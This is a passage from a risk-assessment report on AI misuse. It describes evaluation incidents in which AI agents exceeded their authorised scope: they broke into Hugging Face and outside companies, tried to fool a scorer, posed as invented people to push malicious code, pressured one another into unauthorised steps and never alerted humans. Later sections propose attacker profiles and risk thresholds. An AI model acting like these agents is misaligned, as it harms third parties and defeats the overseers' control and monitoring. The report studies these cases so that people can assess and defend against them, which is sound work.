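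When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its involvement, on 21 July, it thought the agents had been trying to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, the program that marks the test. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. They sought information at Hugging Face that would help them fool it.

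The two explanations overlap. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' attempts. It labeled the scorer as the primary motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or attempts for about 30%.

The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

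The agents clearly went beyond the goal they were given. Their instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw, and one agent wrote that the user had authorised an attack on the target server but not on Hugging Face. Some of their other work had almost no relevant instruction behind it. Several agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the other agents. Nobody had asked them to do this, although OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some settings.

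The evidence about the agents' motives is weaker than the evidence about their actions. It comes from the reasoning the agents wrote down, which may not fully explain their behaviour, and Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the classifications carefully. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and agreed with the company to answer seven questions. OpenAI set the period they could investigate, and they couldn't run the main model themselves. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although agents using that model had taken part in the attack.

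### The three organisations that Claude breached

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation, so there were three victims.

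In each run, Claude had to find a flag in a fictional company's network. Its prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the environment, had left it connected to the internet. Claude needed only basic hacking techniques to get into all three organisations.

The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real in all four of its runs but didn't stop, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. It published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application,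 but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

These cases are harder to classify than the Hugging Face intrusion, because the prompt put no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. Opus 4.7 most clearly exceeded its goal, though in two of its runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. The other two models were mostly pursuing an assigned goal under a false belief. Anthropic still thinks Mythos 5 went too far, whatever it believed. For example, the model tried several ways of getting money to pay for a phone number, which it needed to open the account for publishing the package.

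### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident that month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of cybersecurity challenges with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It posed as several invented people to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

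AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. OpenAI adds that the prompt defined the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but didn't explain how they could use the internet. The agents therefore exceeded their goal, although their limits were less explicit than in OpenAI's test. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude it couldn't solve the task within its limits. But agents also took unsanctioned actions when they had all the instructions they needed.

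The figures imply that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). But the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so the 21% partly reflects its influence on them.

### The Astra simulation

OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra has shown similar behaviour in simulations. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, independent evaluators found that Astra created fake identities and attempted supply-chain attacks on simulated maintainers of open-source projects. Such attacks reach victims through software they rely on. Astra may have gone beyond what the evaluators asked it to do. Socket treats the findings as evidence against OpenAI's claim that Astra behaves much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

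OpenAI says Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Socket reports that in one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra never did.

Both sets of results can be correct, because a model may stay within its limits in one situation and exceed them in another. Comparisons between models also have to separate attempted attacks from completed ones, which depend on skill as well as willingness. Suppose two models each attempt an attack in 30% of runs, but one succeeds in a fifth of its attempts and the other in all of them. The second completes five times as many attacks, so it is more dangerous, even though both are equally inclined to exceed their goals.

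### Whether an agent is a threat actor

One reason to call an agent a threat actor is that it chooses targets and methods. The agents, not anyone at OpenAI, chose to attack Hugging Face and to use the exposed credentials, and some agents directed others. Wijk and colleagues estimate that one coordinating agent, while active, gave out about 10% of all the assignments on the message board. For Hugging Face, the intrusion was much the same problem as one directed by a human.

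The model can also affect how much damage follows from a mistake in a test. Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that a target was real, while Anthropic's internal model stopped. The situations differed, so this doesn't prove that the newer model is safer. But a threat model that listed only the people who ran the tests would leave out such differences between models.

The main objection to treating agents as attackers is that developers and operators are responsible for what their agents do. OpenAI switched off safeguards, set tasks that may have been impossible and launched tens of thousands of agents. On 27 June, its staff traced suspicious activity to an earlier ExploitGym run in which agents were using an improvised message board, and advised that the run didn't have to stop. If OpenAI could blame its agents, it might present its own mistakes as an attack by someone else.

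The incidents also lacked the malice that people usually associate with an attacker. Fortune (2026) reports that a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the intrusion said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Anthropic regards its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning how well the models' behaviour matches what their developers want.

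Anthropic's argument is fairly strong for its own cases, since Claude had been given good reason to think that everything it found was simulated. The argument is much weaker for the Hugging Face intrusion, where OpenAI's agents got past controls that should have kept them offline, and many wrote that what they were doing was out of scope.

An AI agent can be a threat actor even if it isn't to blame for the harm it causes, because a threat model covers possible sources of harm. A zoo's safety plan has to cover the tiger, even though the zoo is liable if the tiger escapes. Developers should likewise include their agents in their threat models and name the people responsible for each agent's task, permissions and monitoring.

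### Propensity in place of intent

In a misuse assessment, the number of attacks depends partly on how many people intend harm. For an agent that exceeds its goal, the equivalent factor is propensity, or how often a model does something when it is able to. Evaluators can measure propensity without deciding whether a model has intentions.

The expected number of incidents is:

N × o × p × s

Here N is the number of runs, o is the share of runs that give the agent an opportunity to cause harm, p is its propensity to take that opportunity, and s is the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose a developer's customers start a million runs, 1% of those runs offer an opportunity, the agent takes 1% of those opportunities, and 10% of its attempts succeed. The expected number of incidents is 10.

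Propensity also depends on the conditions in which the model runs. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. In the invented example, a hundredfold drop would reduce the expected number of incidents from 10 to 0.1. The public version of a model may therefore be much safer than the version its developer tests, but the developer's staff and test partners still use the more dangerous one.

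Evaluators also have to count opportunities correctly. Anthropic recorded six breaches in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. This low rate offers limited reassurance because it combines o, p and s, and most of the runs may never have brought Claude near a real system. In all four runs where Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real, it carried on. Four runs of one test can't establish a general propensity, but they are better evidence than the other runs of what the model does when it notices a real victim.

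The same problem affects AISI's tests for cheating, which it defines as taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to achieve the task's goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Each rate is the share of runs that included an attempt, so tasks with more tempting shortcuts could produce higher rates.

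A model's beliefs about whether a situation is real can also distort the measurement. Mythos 5 might not have published its package if it had accepted that the internet was real. A model that is careful only when real people could get hurt will look dangerous in a test it recognises as fake, and a model will look safe if it is careful only when it suspects it is being tested. AISI can't yet tell when its agents understood that they were acting on the real world, so even a detailed record may not show which kind of model the evaluators have.

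Propensity is also more widely shared than human intent. If one employee decides to steal a model, most of his colleagues probably won't. Every copy of a model has the same tendencies, although different tasks and messages may bring them out. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack quickly joined in.

### Persistence, coordination and respect for scope

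Customers usually want an agent to persist with difficult work, but an agent that never gives up on an impossible task eventually runs out of legitimate things to try. OpenAI found that agents that used an extremely large amount of reasoning were mainly responsible for the incident, and that some turned to riskier strategies as they went on. Evaluators who stop a test after an hour might see only the legitimate attempts.

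By coordinating, the agents did things that probably none of them could have done alone. They quickly shared what each one discovered, as people in a collective do. They could also ask one another for sacrifices that people might refuse, and some agreed to end their own runs early so that others could learn how the scorer worked.

A message from one agent could lead another to act despite its reluctance. One agent paused because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, but it went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Agents also sometimes restrained one another. When one proposed emailing a dataset's owner to request access, another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first dropped the idea.

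These agents mostly understood their limits. They often wrote that the attack was out of scope or unethical and then took part anyway, though a few refused. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried to. Evaluators who only ask a model what it is allowed to do might therefore get correct answers from a model that would break those rules.

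### Testing what agents do unasked

To measure these tendencies, evaluators could give agents legitimate tasks inside a simulated network that also contains other organisations' systems. An out-of-scope shortcut would make some of the tasks much easier. The evaluators would then vary one condition at a time:

| Condition | Comparison | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Solvable or impossible task | Whether the agent reports the problem or takes the shortcut |
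| Limits | Stated or unstated | Whether clear instructions reduce unsanctioned actions |
| Other agents | None, or many with a shared channel | Whether they encourage or restrain one another |
| Time | One hour or several days | Whether the agent tries riskier methods as it goes on |
| Safeguards | Public version or internal test version | How much safety depends on the safeguards |

Assessors should record attempts separately from successes, so that they don't mistake a more skilled model for a more willing one. They should also note whether the agent appears to believe the systems are real, and whether it stops once it recognises that it has gone too far.

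Rare behaviour matters when a developer runs tens of thousands of agents at once, because one agent that attacks an outside company could share its method with the others. A small test such as AISI's 122 runs can reveal a common problem but can't rule out a rare one, and the same limit applies to testing for rare successes in a human collective.

The developer's own tests need a threat model too, since the Hugging Face, Anthropic and AISI incidents all happened during evaluations. This threat model should include how long staff would take to notice an agent that has exceeded its goal. AISI stopped its runs within an hour of a security alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. OpenAI's alert came 11 days after the agents set up their July message board. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, and the company found it in July.

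OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company improved the monitoring after learning of the breach. A fairer test would use a kind of misbehaviour that the monitoring's designers had not seen.

Evaluators should also watch for these tendencies during training. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and that the training then reinforced it. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs caused an agent's misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. Without that information, a developer might secure the test environment that failed in July but train the same tendencies into the next model.

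## Describing attackers by attributes instead of skill rank

A technician with a valid login, a beginner with a coding agent and most members of a hacking channel on Discord would all come near the bottom of a skill ranking. They are dangerous for different reasons, which the ranking doesn't show. An attribute-based profile describes an actor's properties separately, without assuming that one follows from another. Duggan's 2005 table for Sandia also graded attackers on separate characteristics but used fixed combinations, whereas Zhang lets evaluators combine the values freely.

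### Zhang's six attributes

Each attribute has five tiers, except infrastructure, which has four.

| Attribute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (S) | Prompts models through existing interfaces | Runs a model on systems they control | Builds tools and workflows around models | Alters model weights | Makes breakthroughs |
| Prior domain knowledge (P) | None | Knows concepts, can follow a protocol | Has some expertise, can plan | Works and troubleshoots alone | Has intuitive mastery |
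| Organisational capacity (C) | One to four people who do everything | 4–12 people, informal leader | 12–30 people, defined roles | 30–100 people, central command | Over 100 people, lasting institutional knowledge |
| Operational infrastructure (I) | Public resources | Restricted or institutional access | Own purpose-built facilities | Large, lasting facilities | – |
| Financial capacity (F) | Under $1,000 | $1,000–$50,000 | $50,000–$1 million | $1–10 million | Over $10 million |
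| Time horizon (T) | Under a day | A day to a week | A week to a month | One to six months | Over six months |

Technical sophistication covers only what someone can do with AI models. Skill in the field where the harm would occur, such as virology or hacking, counts as domain knowledge. An excellent hacker who has only typed questions into a chatbot is therefore S1 for technical sophistication and P5 for domain knowledge. Infrastructure covers what an actor already has, excluding anything he could still buy, which counts as financial capacity.

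Zhang based the money tiers on the costs of real attacks. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000 in 2026 prices, and the sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo cost about $69 million. The evidence for the time tiers is less consistent. For physical attacks, Zhang used the planning time in 272 American terrorism cases. For cyberattacks, Zhang used the time intruders spent in a network before anyone noticed, a median of 14 days in 2025. This second measure leaves out preparation, so a hacker who prepared for five months and was noticed after two days in the network would be recorded as taking two days. Zhang acknowledges the mismatch and treats both datasets as rough proxies.

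A profile is a row of six values. One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised microbiologist with graduate training who works alone, can use a university laboratory, has little money and has pursued his aim for several months. His profile is [S2, P3, C1, I2, F1, T4]. There are 5 × 5 × 5 × 4 × 5 × 5 = 12,500 possible profiles. An evaluator who is unsure of a value, or is describing a varied population, can give a range such as T1–T3.

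Profiles also make it clearer when one test can stand in for another. If actor A is at least as high as actor B on every attribute, A should be able to do anything B can do with the same model, so if A fails, evaluators can skip B. The microbiologist covers 2 × 3 × 1 × 2 × 1 × 4 = 48 profiles in this way, including his own. Zhang's other example, a criminal gang of five at [S3, P2, C2, I3, F3, T2], covers 216. A single ranking would have to put one above the other, but neither covers the other, because the microbiologist has more knowledge and time while the gang is higher on the other four attributes.

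### Intel, STIX and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience

Intel developed a similar scheme almost twenty years earlier. *Threat Agent Library Helps Identify Information Security Risks* (Casey, 2007) describes 22 typical actors, from government spies to untrained employees, using eight attributes: intent, access, outcome, limits, resources, skill, objective and visibility. Unlike Zhang's matrix, Intel's library separates insiders from outsiders and includes people who cause damage by mistake. But each level of resources implies a minimum level of skill, so the library partly keeps the link between skill and resources that a skill ranking assumes.

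STIX, a format for sharing threat information, has separate lists for an actor's type, role and sophistication. *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025), published by OASIS, the standards body that maintains the format, separates skill from resources because a highly skilled attacker may have very little money and an unskilled one may have a crime ring's resources. The roles suit hired attackers well, since an analyst can label the client a "sponsor" and the person who writes the malware a "malware-author".

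Zhang reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, separates individuals from groups when it describes biological threat actors, then rates their abilities in AI research, training foundation models, customising models and biological research. This scheme describes AI skills in more detail than Zhang's single attribute, but it covers only biological threats.

### Profiles for three actors

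The following actors are invented, but they resemble people in earlier sections:

- The insider is a technician at an AI developer who wants to copy a restricted file. He knows the basics of hacking, uses ordinary chatbots, has a few thousand dollars and can wait more than six months.
- The operator knows nothing about hacking and gives an agent a one-line goal. He has $5,000 and three weeks, roughly what the most active Cairn operator used.
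- The collective is a channel with 200 members. The best can write exploits and alter model weights, one has a contractor's login, and most can only copy what others post.

| Attribute | Insider | Unskilled operator with an agent | Loose collective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | S1 | S1 | S1–S4 |
| Knowledge of hacking | P2 | P1 | P1–P4 |
| Organisation | C1 | C1 | C2 or C5 |
| Infrastructure | I2 | I1 | I1–I2 |
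| Money | F2 | F2 | F1 |
| Time | T5 | T3 | T1–T3 |

The collective fits the organisation tiers badly. It has enough people for the top tier but no central command or defined roles, and in Zhang's tiers, larger groups are also better organised. The range S1–S4 also doesn't show whether one member or fifty can alter a model's weights, or how quickly those members' tools reach the rest.

The insider is at least as high as the operator on all six attributes, but evaluators could safely test the insider instead of the operator only if they gave him the same agent and let him attack as many targets. If the insider only asked a chatbot about one system, the test would reveal little about a beginner whose agent attacks a thousand websites.

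### How much capability each actor needs

Suppose evaluators are measuring how well a model can find and exploit known flaws in web applications. An insider wants to get into one internal application. He is already on the company's network and can see which version of the software the application runs, so an explanation of the flaw may be all he needs from the model. But a failed attempt could trigger an alarm, so he may get only one try.

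The operator needs the agent to carry out the whole attack, including choosing targets and recovering from errors, but he doesn't care which site it gets into. The collective needs one working exploit that its members can share, and all 200 of them can use the model to try to make one.

The chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the success rate of each attempt. For that chance to be 50%, p must be 1 − 0.5^(1/n). The numbers of attempts in the table are invented.

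| Actor | Help needed from the model | Attempts | Success rate per attempt for a 50% chance overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | An explanation | 1 | 50% |
| Collective | A reusable exploit | 200 | 0.35% |
| Operator | The whole attack | 1,000 | 0.07% |

Real attempts are often linked, so the collective and the operator would probably need higher rates than these. But the differences are large enough that no single score can show when the model becomes dangerous. An agent that completes 1% of attacks would almost certainly get the operator into at least one site. A model that can only explain flaws, however accurately, might do little for the operator but could be all the insider needs.

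### What the six attributes leave out

The second infrastructure tier (I2) includes legitimate access, university laboratories, regulated materials and private code. The insider and Zhang's microbiologist are therefore both I2, although the insider has no laboratory and the microbiologist can't log in to an AI developer's network. Zhang puts the gang at I3, but it can't log in to one either, so evaluators can't assume that a test of I3 covers I2. A list of what the actor can enter, copy or change would work better than a tier, because access to a water plant can't be ranked above or below access to a bank.

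Zhang deliberately left out intent, choosing attributes that describe an actor's capacity to cause harm. Intel included intent, but Casey defines a hostile actor as one who "starts with the intent to harm" and a friendly actor as one who causes harm only by accident or mistake. An office worker who decides to commit fraud after two years of using a model fits neither definition. Intel (2015) later added motivation to its library so that defenders could adapt their controls to different attackers. An assessment of AI misuse would also need to record whether the actor formed the intent before or after gaining access to the model, and what might change that intent.

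The matrix also has no entry for the number of parallel attempts. Money and time limit that number but don't determine it. The Cairn operator's agents attacked more than 1,200 sites, while a person working by hand with the same money and time might have managed only a few. The number also depends on the price of running a model, so evaluators would need to update the entry as prices change.

A separate attribute should show how much of the work an actor delegates to an agent. Two beginners could both be rated S1 and P1 even if one asks a chatbot for advice and the other hands an agent the entire attack. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the first had about a 5% chance of completing the attack and the second a 53% chance.

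An actor's risk of punishment depends on their age, location and ability to hide, and the matrix includes none of these. Intel's library covers some of this with its "limits" attribute, which describes how far someone is willing to break the law, and its "visibility" attribute, which describes whether they want to conceal themselves. But willingness to break the law is different from the risk of punishment. A hacker who is willing to commit serious crimes may still avoid them in a country where he expects to go to prison.

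The matrix is hardest to apply to actors that aren't human. Zhang defines domain knowledge as expertise "independent of what AI can provide", a definition that makes little sense for an AI agent. Technical sophistication is an actor's ability to use AI models, but an agent is itself a model. Intel's library was also limited to people, although some departments added a category for fires, floods and pandemics. Evaluators could likewise describe agents separately, by their permissions, running time, number of copies and tendency to exceed their goals.

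### Choosing a few profiles to test

Evaluators can't test even 12,500 profiles, and adding these five attributes, with three values each, would bring the total to about three million (12,500 × 3⁵).

Intel's eight attributes allow at least 38,400 combinations, but its team defined only 22 actors. Casey explains that assessors used to consider dozens of combinations of money and skill for internal spies, which needlessly added days or weeks to assessments. In one manufacturing project, the library cut assessment time by an estimated 30%, mainly because participants no longer had to agree on definitions from scratch, so the figure doesn't show that the assessment became more accurate. Intel's *Prioritizing Information Security Risks with Threat Agent Risk Assessment* (2010) describes how to narrow the huge number of possible attacks to the most likely exposures.

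Focusing on likely attacks makes sense for a company defending its own network. A developer that releases a model to millions of people also has to consider unlikely attackers, so it could test a few profiles that differ as much as possible. Evaluators would start with the profile that concerns them most, then repeatedly add the one furthest from those already chosen. A simple measure of the distance between two profiles is the sum of their differences in tier across attributes.

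Suppose the evaluators can run only three tests and have four candidates: Zhang's microbiologist, Zhang's gang, the invented insider, and the invented operator. They start with the microbiologist, then add the gang because it is furthest from him, at a distance of 8. They choose the operator third because it is 6 from the microbiologist and 8 from the gang, while the insider is only 4 from the microbiologist.

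The method fails here because it treats a university laboratory and a developer's network as the same kind of access. If access were a separate attribute, the insider and the microbiologist would be further apart. Evaluators should therefore add the missing attributes before choosing actors, and check that the rule hasn't excluded one they have good reason to fear.

### False precision

Exact codes can make a rough guess look like a measurement. Some of Zhang's own codes don't seem to match the examples. Zhang gives the microbiologist S2, but S1 fits better because the microbiologist has little experience with AI beyond basic consumer interfaces. Zhang gives the gang I3, which requires infrastructure that the actor owns and controls, but the gang rents its infrastructure. If Zhang can choose codes that don't match the descriptions, other evaluators will probably disagree about which codes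 to use.

If each of the microbiologist's values could be one tier too high or too low, his true profile could be any of 324. Calculating the distances between profiles also treats all steps between tiers as equally large, though a step from T1 to T2 may mean a few more days, while a step from F4 to F5 may mean tens of millions of dollars.

Ranges can express some of this uncertainty. Evaluators could also move one value at a time up or down a tier and check whether they would still choose the same test. Another advantage of the codes is that readers can find mistakes in them. Anyone can check "rented infrastructure" against the definition of I3, but a phrase like "moderately capable actor" is too vague to prove wrong.

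### Categories that become outdated

Lists of attacker types can also be out of date. The current version of STIX became a standard in June 2021 (OASIS, 2021). Its editors didn't add a type for companies that sell attack tools and services until the April 2025 corrections, although such companies had existed for years.

AI agents may have made some of the skill grades outdated too. In OASIS's definitions, actors at the lowest grade can't launch targeted attacks, and those at the next grade can't do their own research on targets. The attacker in the OALABS logs left that research to Claude. Similarly, Zhang's third tier of technical sophistication describes people who can build systems that coordinate AI through many steps, but a beginner can now download one such system, Cairn.

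Casey found that actors' attributes generally stay the same while the threat they pose changes, so Intel reviewed its threat ratings every six months. The library had 23 actors in July 2016, only one more than in 2007, according to a message in the OASIS archive (OASIS, 2016). This suggests that a carefully chosen list can last, although a list can also stay the same because nobody revises it. For AI misuse, evaluators could keep the attributes but regularly update the tier definitions. They would need to date each version, because an S3 actor in 2028 may be able to do much more than one in 2026.

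### Checking profiles against real cases

Zhang judged the matrix against 13 criteria from an established method for developing taxonomies. One requires the developer to examine all the things to be classified, or a representative sample. Zhang considers this criterion met because the attributes come from a review of threat research. However, Zhang did not classify a sample of real attackers, and both worked examples are hypothetical. The money and time tiers are based on real data, but that data doesn't show that the six values together predict who could cause harm with AI.

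For *A Field Guide to Insider Threat* (2015), Intel combined the library with case histories, databases of insider incidents and law enforcement records to identify the most common types of insider and their main methods. Researchers could study AI misuse in a similar way by having two people code each documented case separately. If the two often disagreed, the tiers would need clearer definitions.

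The researchers would then need to test whether the profiles predict harm better than skill alone. The risk scores in Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts are a possible benchmark, since users' skill accounted for only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. But those scores already include the user's intent and how much the model could help, so a profile that recorded intent and delegation would match them partly by definition. A fairer test would use a separate measure of harm, such as how many systems each attacker got into, though it would still leave out undetected attackers.

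## From attacker profiles to tests and thresholds

An attacker profile can change a release decision only if evaluators design a test around it and the developer has said which result would lead to stronger safeguards. The following example applies this procedure to one profile, using invented figures.

### One profile from description to risk estimate

The actor is a billing clerk at a hospital group. She has an ordinary staff login, no technical training, $1,000 and two weeks. She has used a coding agent for a year to tidy spreadsheets. After losing a dispute with her manager, she decides to shut down the patient records system. She probably gets only one serious attempt, because the hospital will lock her account if it notices what she is doing.

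The evaluators write all this down before they test the model, along with a reason for each value and the result that would cross the threshold. Otherwise, a developer with an awkward result could decide afterwards that the volunteers were too skilled or had too much time.

| Profile | Matching choice in the test |
|---|---|
| No technical training | Office workers who have never programmed |
| Ordinary staff login | A login to a copy of a hospital network, with no real patients |
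| Coding agent | The public version of the agent, with its usual safeguards |
| $1,000 and two weeks | The same limits for every volunteer |
| One attempt | The trial ends when the practice security team locks the account |

A second group gets everything except the agent. Suppose 9 of the 60 volunteers who have the agent manage to shut down the records system (15%), compared with 1 of the 60 who don't have it (about 2%). With so few volunteers, the true rate for people with the agent could plausibly be from 8% to 26%.

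To estimate the risk, the evaluators need to know how many people resemble the clerk and how many of them would try. If 500,000 hospital employees have similar access and one in 100,000 tries each year, there will be five attempts a year. At a 15% success rate, they would cause an average of 0.75 shutdowns a year, compared with 0.08 without the agent, so the agent adds about two shutdowns every three years.

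Given the uncertainty in the trial, the estimate of 0.75 shutdowns a year could be anything from 0.4 to 1.3. But the share of employees who would try is a guess, and if it were ten times higher, the estimate would be 7.5. Recruiting more volunteers would therefore improve the estimate much less than finding out how often hospital employees sabotage their employers.

### Rewriting a threshold sentence

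*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), from the University of California, Berkeley, compares developers' thresholds for cyberattacks. It quotes Microsoft's High level, which requires "meaningful uplift to a low- to medium-skilled actor's ability" to carry out highly disruptive attacks. The examples are new chains of zero-day exploits and complex malware. The clerk has little skill and wants to cause serious disruption, but she may need neither exploits nor malware, because she already has a login. The quoted wording also doesn't specify how much uplift is meaningful or how many attempts the actor gets.

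A version for the clerk's profile could read: "With the model, at least one in ten people who have an ordinary staff login and no technical training can shut down a critical service within two weeks for under $1,000, compared with fewer than one in twenty without it." Microsoft could keep its general sentence in its policy and publish a dated list of specific versions, one for each profile it tests.

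Developers have occasionally included numbers in their thresholds. Magic's threshold includes a tenfold reduction in an expert's costs. Jackson and colleagues report that OpenAI suggested, in its 2023 draft framework, treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled operators' productivity on important hacking tasks. OpenAI later dropped this measure, and Jackson and colleagues don't know why.

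Even a precise threshold needs a rule for uncertain results. The clerk trial's best estimate is 15%, but its range of 8% to 26% includes the 10% limit. This result isn't enough to require stronger safeguards if the developer waits for proof that the model has crossed the threshold, but it is enough if the developer acts whenever a test can't rule that out. OpenAI says it has sometimes followed the more cautious rule. In August 2026, it restricted work on Astra when it could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattacks, before making a final determination, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

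### Several kinds of attacker in one model

Jackson and colleagues propose estimating risk with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables, called nodes, connected by arrows. Each node has several possible states, whose probabilities add up to 1. One of their examples is the quality of an AI-generated payload, the harmful part of an attack, which could be expert-level or worse. An arrow from one node to another means that the first node's state affects the second node's probabilities. When new evidence changes one node, an algorithm updates the others.

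To build a network, researchers break a threshold into measurable variables, decide which affect which, and estimate the probabilities. The paper's case study on phishing considers how AI could make messages more realistic, tailor them to targets, automate the attackers' infrastructure and increase the number of attacks. It also covers AI tools that defend against phishing.

An assessor could add a node for the type of attacker, with arrows to nodes for access, number of attempts and chance of success. The expected yearly loss is then the sum over all types of attacker:

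L = Σ nᵢ × sᵢ × hᵢ

Here nᵢ is the number of attempts by attackers of type i, sᵢ is their success rate and hᵢ is the average loss per successful attempt. The next table applies the formula to two types, again with invented figures.

| | Unskilled operators with agents | Expert team |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 20,000 | 4 |
| Success rate without the model | 2% | 20% |
| Success rate with the model | 8% | 25% |
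| Average loss per success | $50,000 | $40 million |
| Expected yearly loss with the model | $80 million | $40 million |
| Part of that loss added by the model | $60 million | $8 million |

Each success by the expert team does 800 times as much damage as a success by an unskilled operator, but the unskilled operators cause twice the total loss. They also account for most of the loss that the model adds. An assessor who tested only the experts would find $8 million of the $68 million in added loss.

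The developer should still consider the experts. If one in a hundred of their successes costs $1 billion, there is roughly a 1% chance of such a disaster each year, while the unskilled operators may have no realistic chance of causing one. A threshold based on single incidents would capture the disaster but miss the operators' $80 million, which is spread over 1,600 break-ins. A threshold based on average losses would include that $80 million but obscure the risk of disaster, because an average doesn't distinguish a rare catastrophe from a steady stream of thefts. A Bayesian network can estimate both the chance of a disaster and the average loss, so a developer could set a limit for each.

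A network can also show which attackers a change would affect. If a new model is better at finding flaws, both groups become more dangerous. A better filter might stop many of the operators but not an expert team that has stolen the weights.

### Where the probabilities come from

Jackson and colleagues want to combine historical data, academic research, tests of models and expert opinion. They suggest weighting an expert's estimate as if it came from a hypothetical dataset. Suppose an expert thinks the clerk has a 10% chance of success, and the assessor treats this as 2 successes in 20 observations. Adding the trial's 9 successes in 60 gives 11 in 80, or about 14%. If the assessor trusts the expert enough to use a weight of 200 observations, the result is 29 in 260, or about 11%. Because the weight affects the result, an assessor should publish it.

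The researchers acknowledge that these inputs can be biased. For example, security companies may exaggerate phishing to sell more protection, which matters here because the case study is about phishing. There is also little or no data on AI-enabled cyber incidents. The researchers argue that Bayesian networks have been useful in other fields with sparse data, such as research on ship collisions and damage to ecosystems. This is only partly reassuring, because attackers adapt to defences in a way that ships do not.

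A network's main advantage over a label such as "high risk" is that critics can see which number they disagree with, though it doesn't make the guesses more accurate. The researchers suggest checking whether a network would have predicted later incidents, such as GTG-1002's campaign, from the data available beforehand. They also say that statistics can't settle how much risk is intolerable, because that is a decision for society.

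### Learning from incidents and account bans

Assessors should use incidents to update the profiles as well as the probabilities. After the reported access to Mythos Preview, for example, an assessor could add a contractor's login to the profile of an online collective. A developer could update the profiles every few months and record which incident led to each change.

But developers and victims can report only the cases they detect. Suppose a developer bans 90 beginners and 10 professionals for attempted hacking. If its monitoring catches 60% of beginners but only 5% of professionals, there were about 150 beginners and 200 professionals. Professionals made up 10% of the bans but 57% of the attackers. A developer that updated its profiles from the raw bans would worry mostly about beginners.

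Incident reports have a different bias, toward attacks that victims notice. A company knows immediately when its files have been encrypted for ransom, but it may never find out that a spy has stolen from it. Victims may also not know whether the attacker used AI.

A developer could estimate what its monitoring misses by having testers imitate each profile on ordinary accounts and counting how many are caught. It could also compare the attackers it has banned with those found by others. Suppose it has banned 100 attackers, and police and victims have separately identified 50 who used its model. If 10 people are on both lists, the developer banned a fifth of the attackers that others found. This suggests that its 100 bans are about a fifth of all attackers, for a total of about 500 (100 × 50 ÷ 10). The estimate will be too low if both lists miss the same careful people, which is likely.

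The absence of detected cases can be misleading too. If an employee misuses an internal model once a year and monitoring catches one case in ten, the developer will detect no misuse in nine years out of ten. A fall in bans is hard to interpret because attackers may have stopped, learned to hide or moved to a downloadable model.

### What current rules ask about attackers

Developers that sign the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI have to describe scenarios in which a serious risk could occur. When they test a model, their elicitation has to match what the misusers in those scenarios could achieve. They also have to state which threat actors their security is meant to stop, including insiders. These requirements come fairly close to requiring attacker profiles, though signatories still decide how detailed to make them.

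In its voluntary draft guidance on misuse risk from January 2025, the US standards agency NIST recommends that developers describe who might misuse a model and how.

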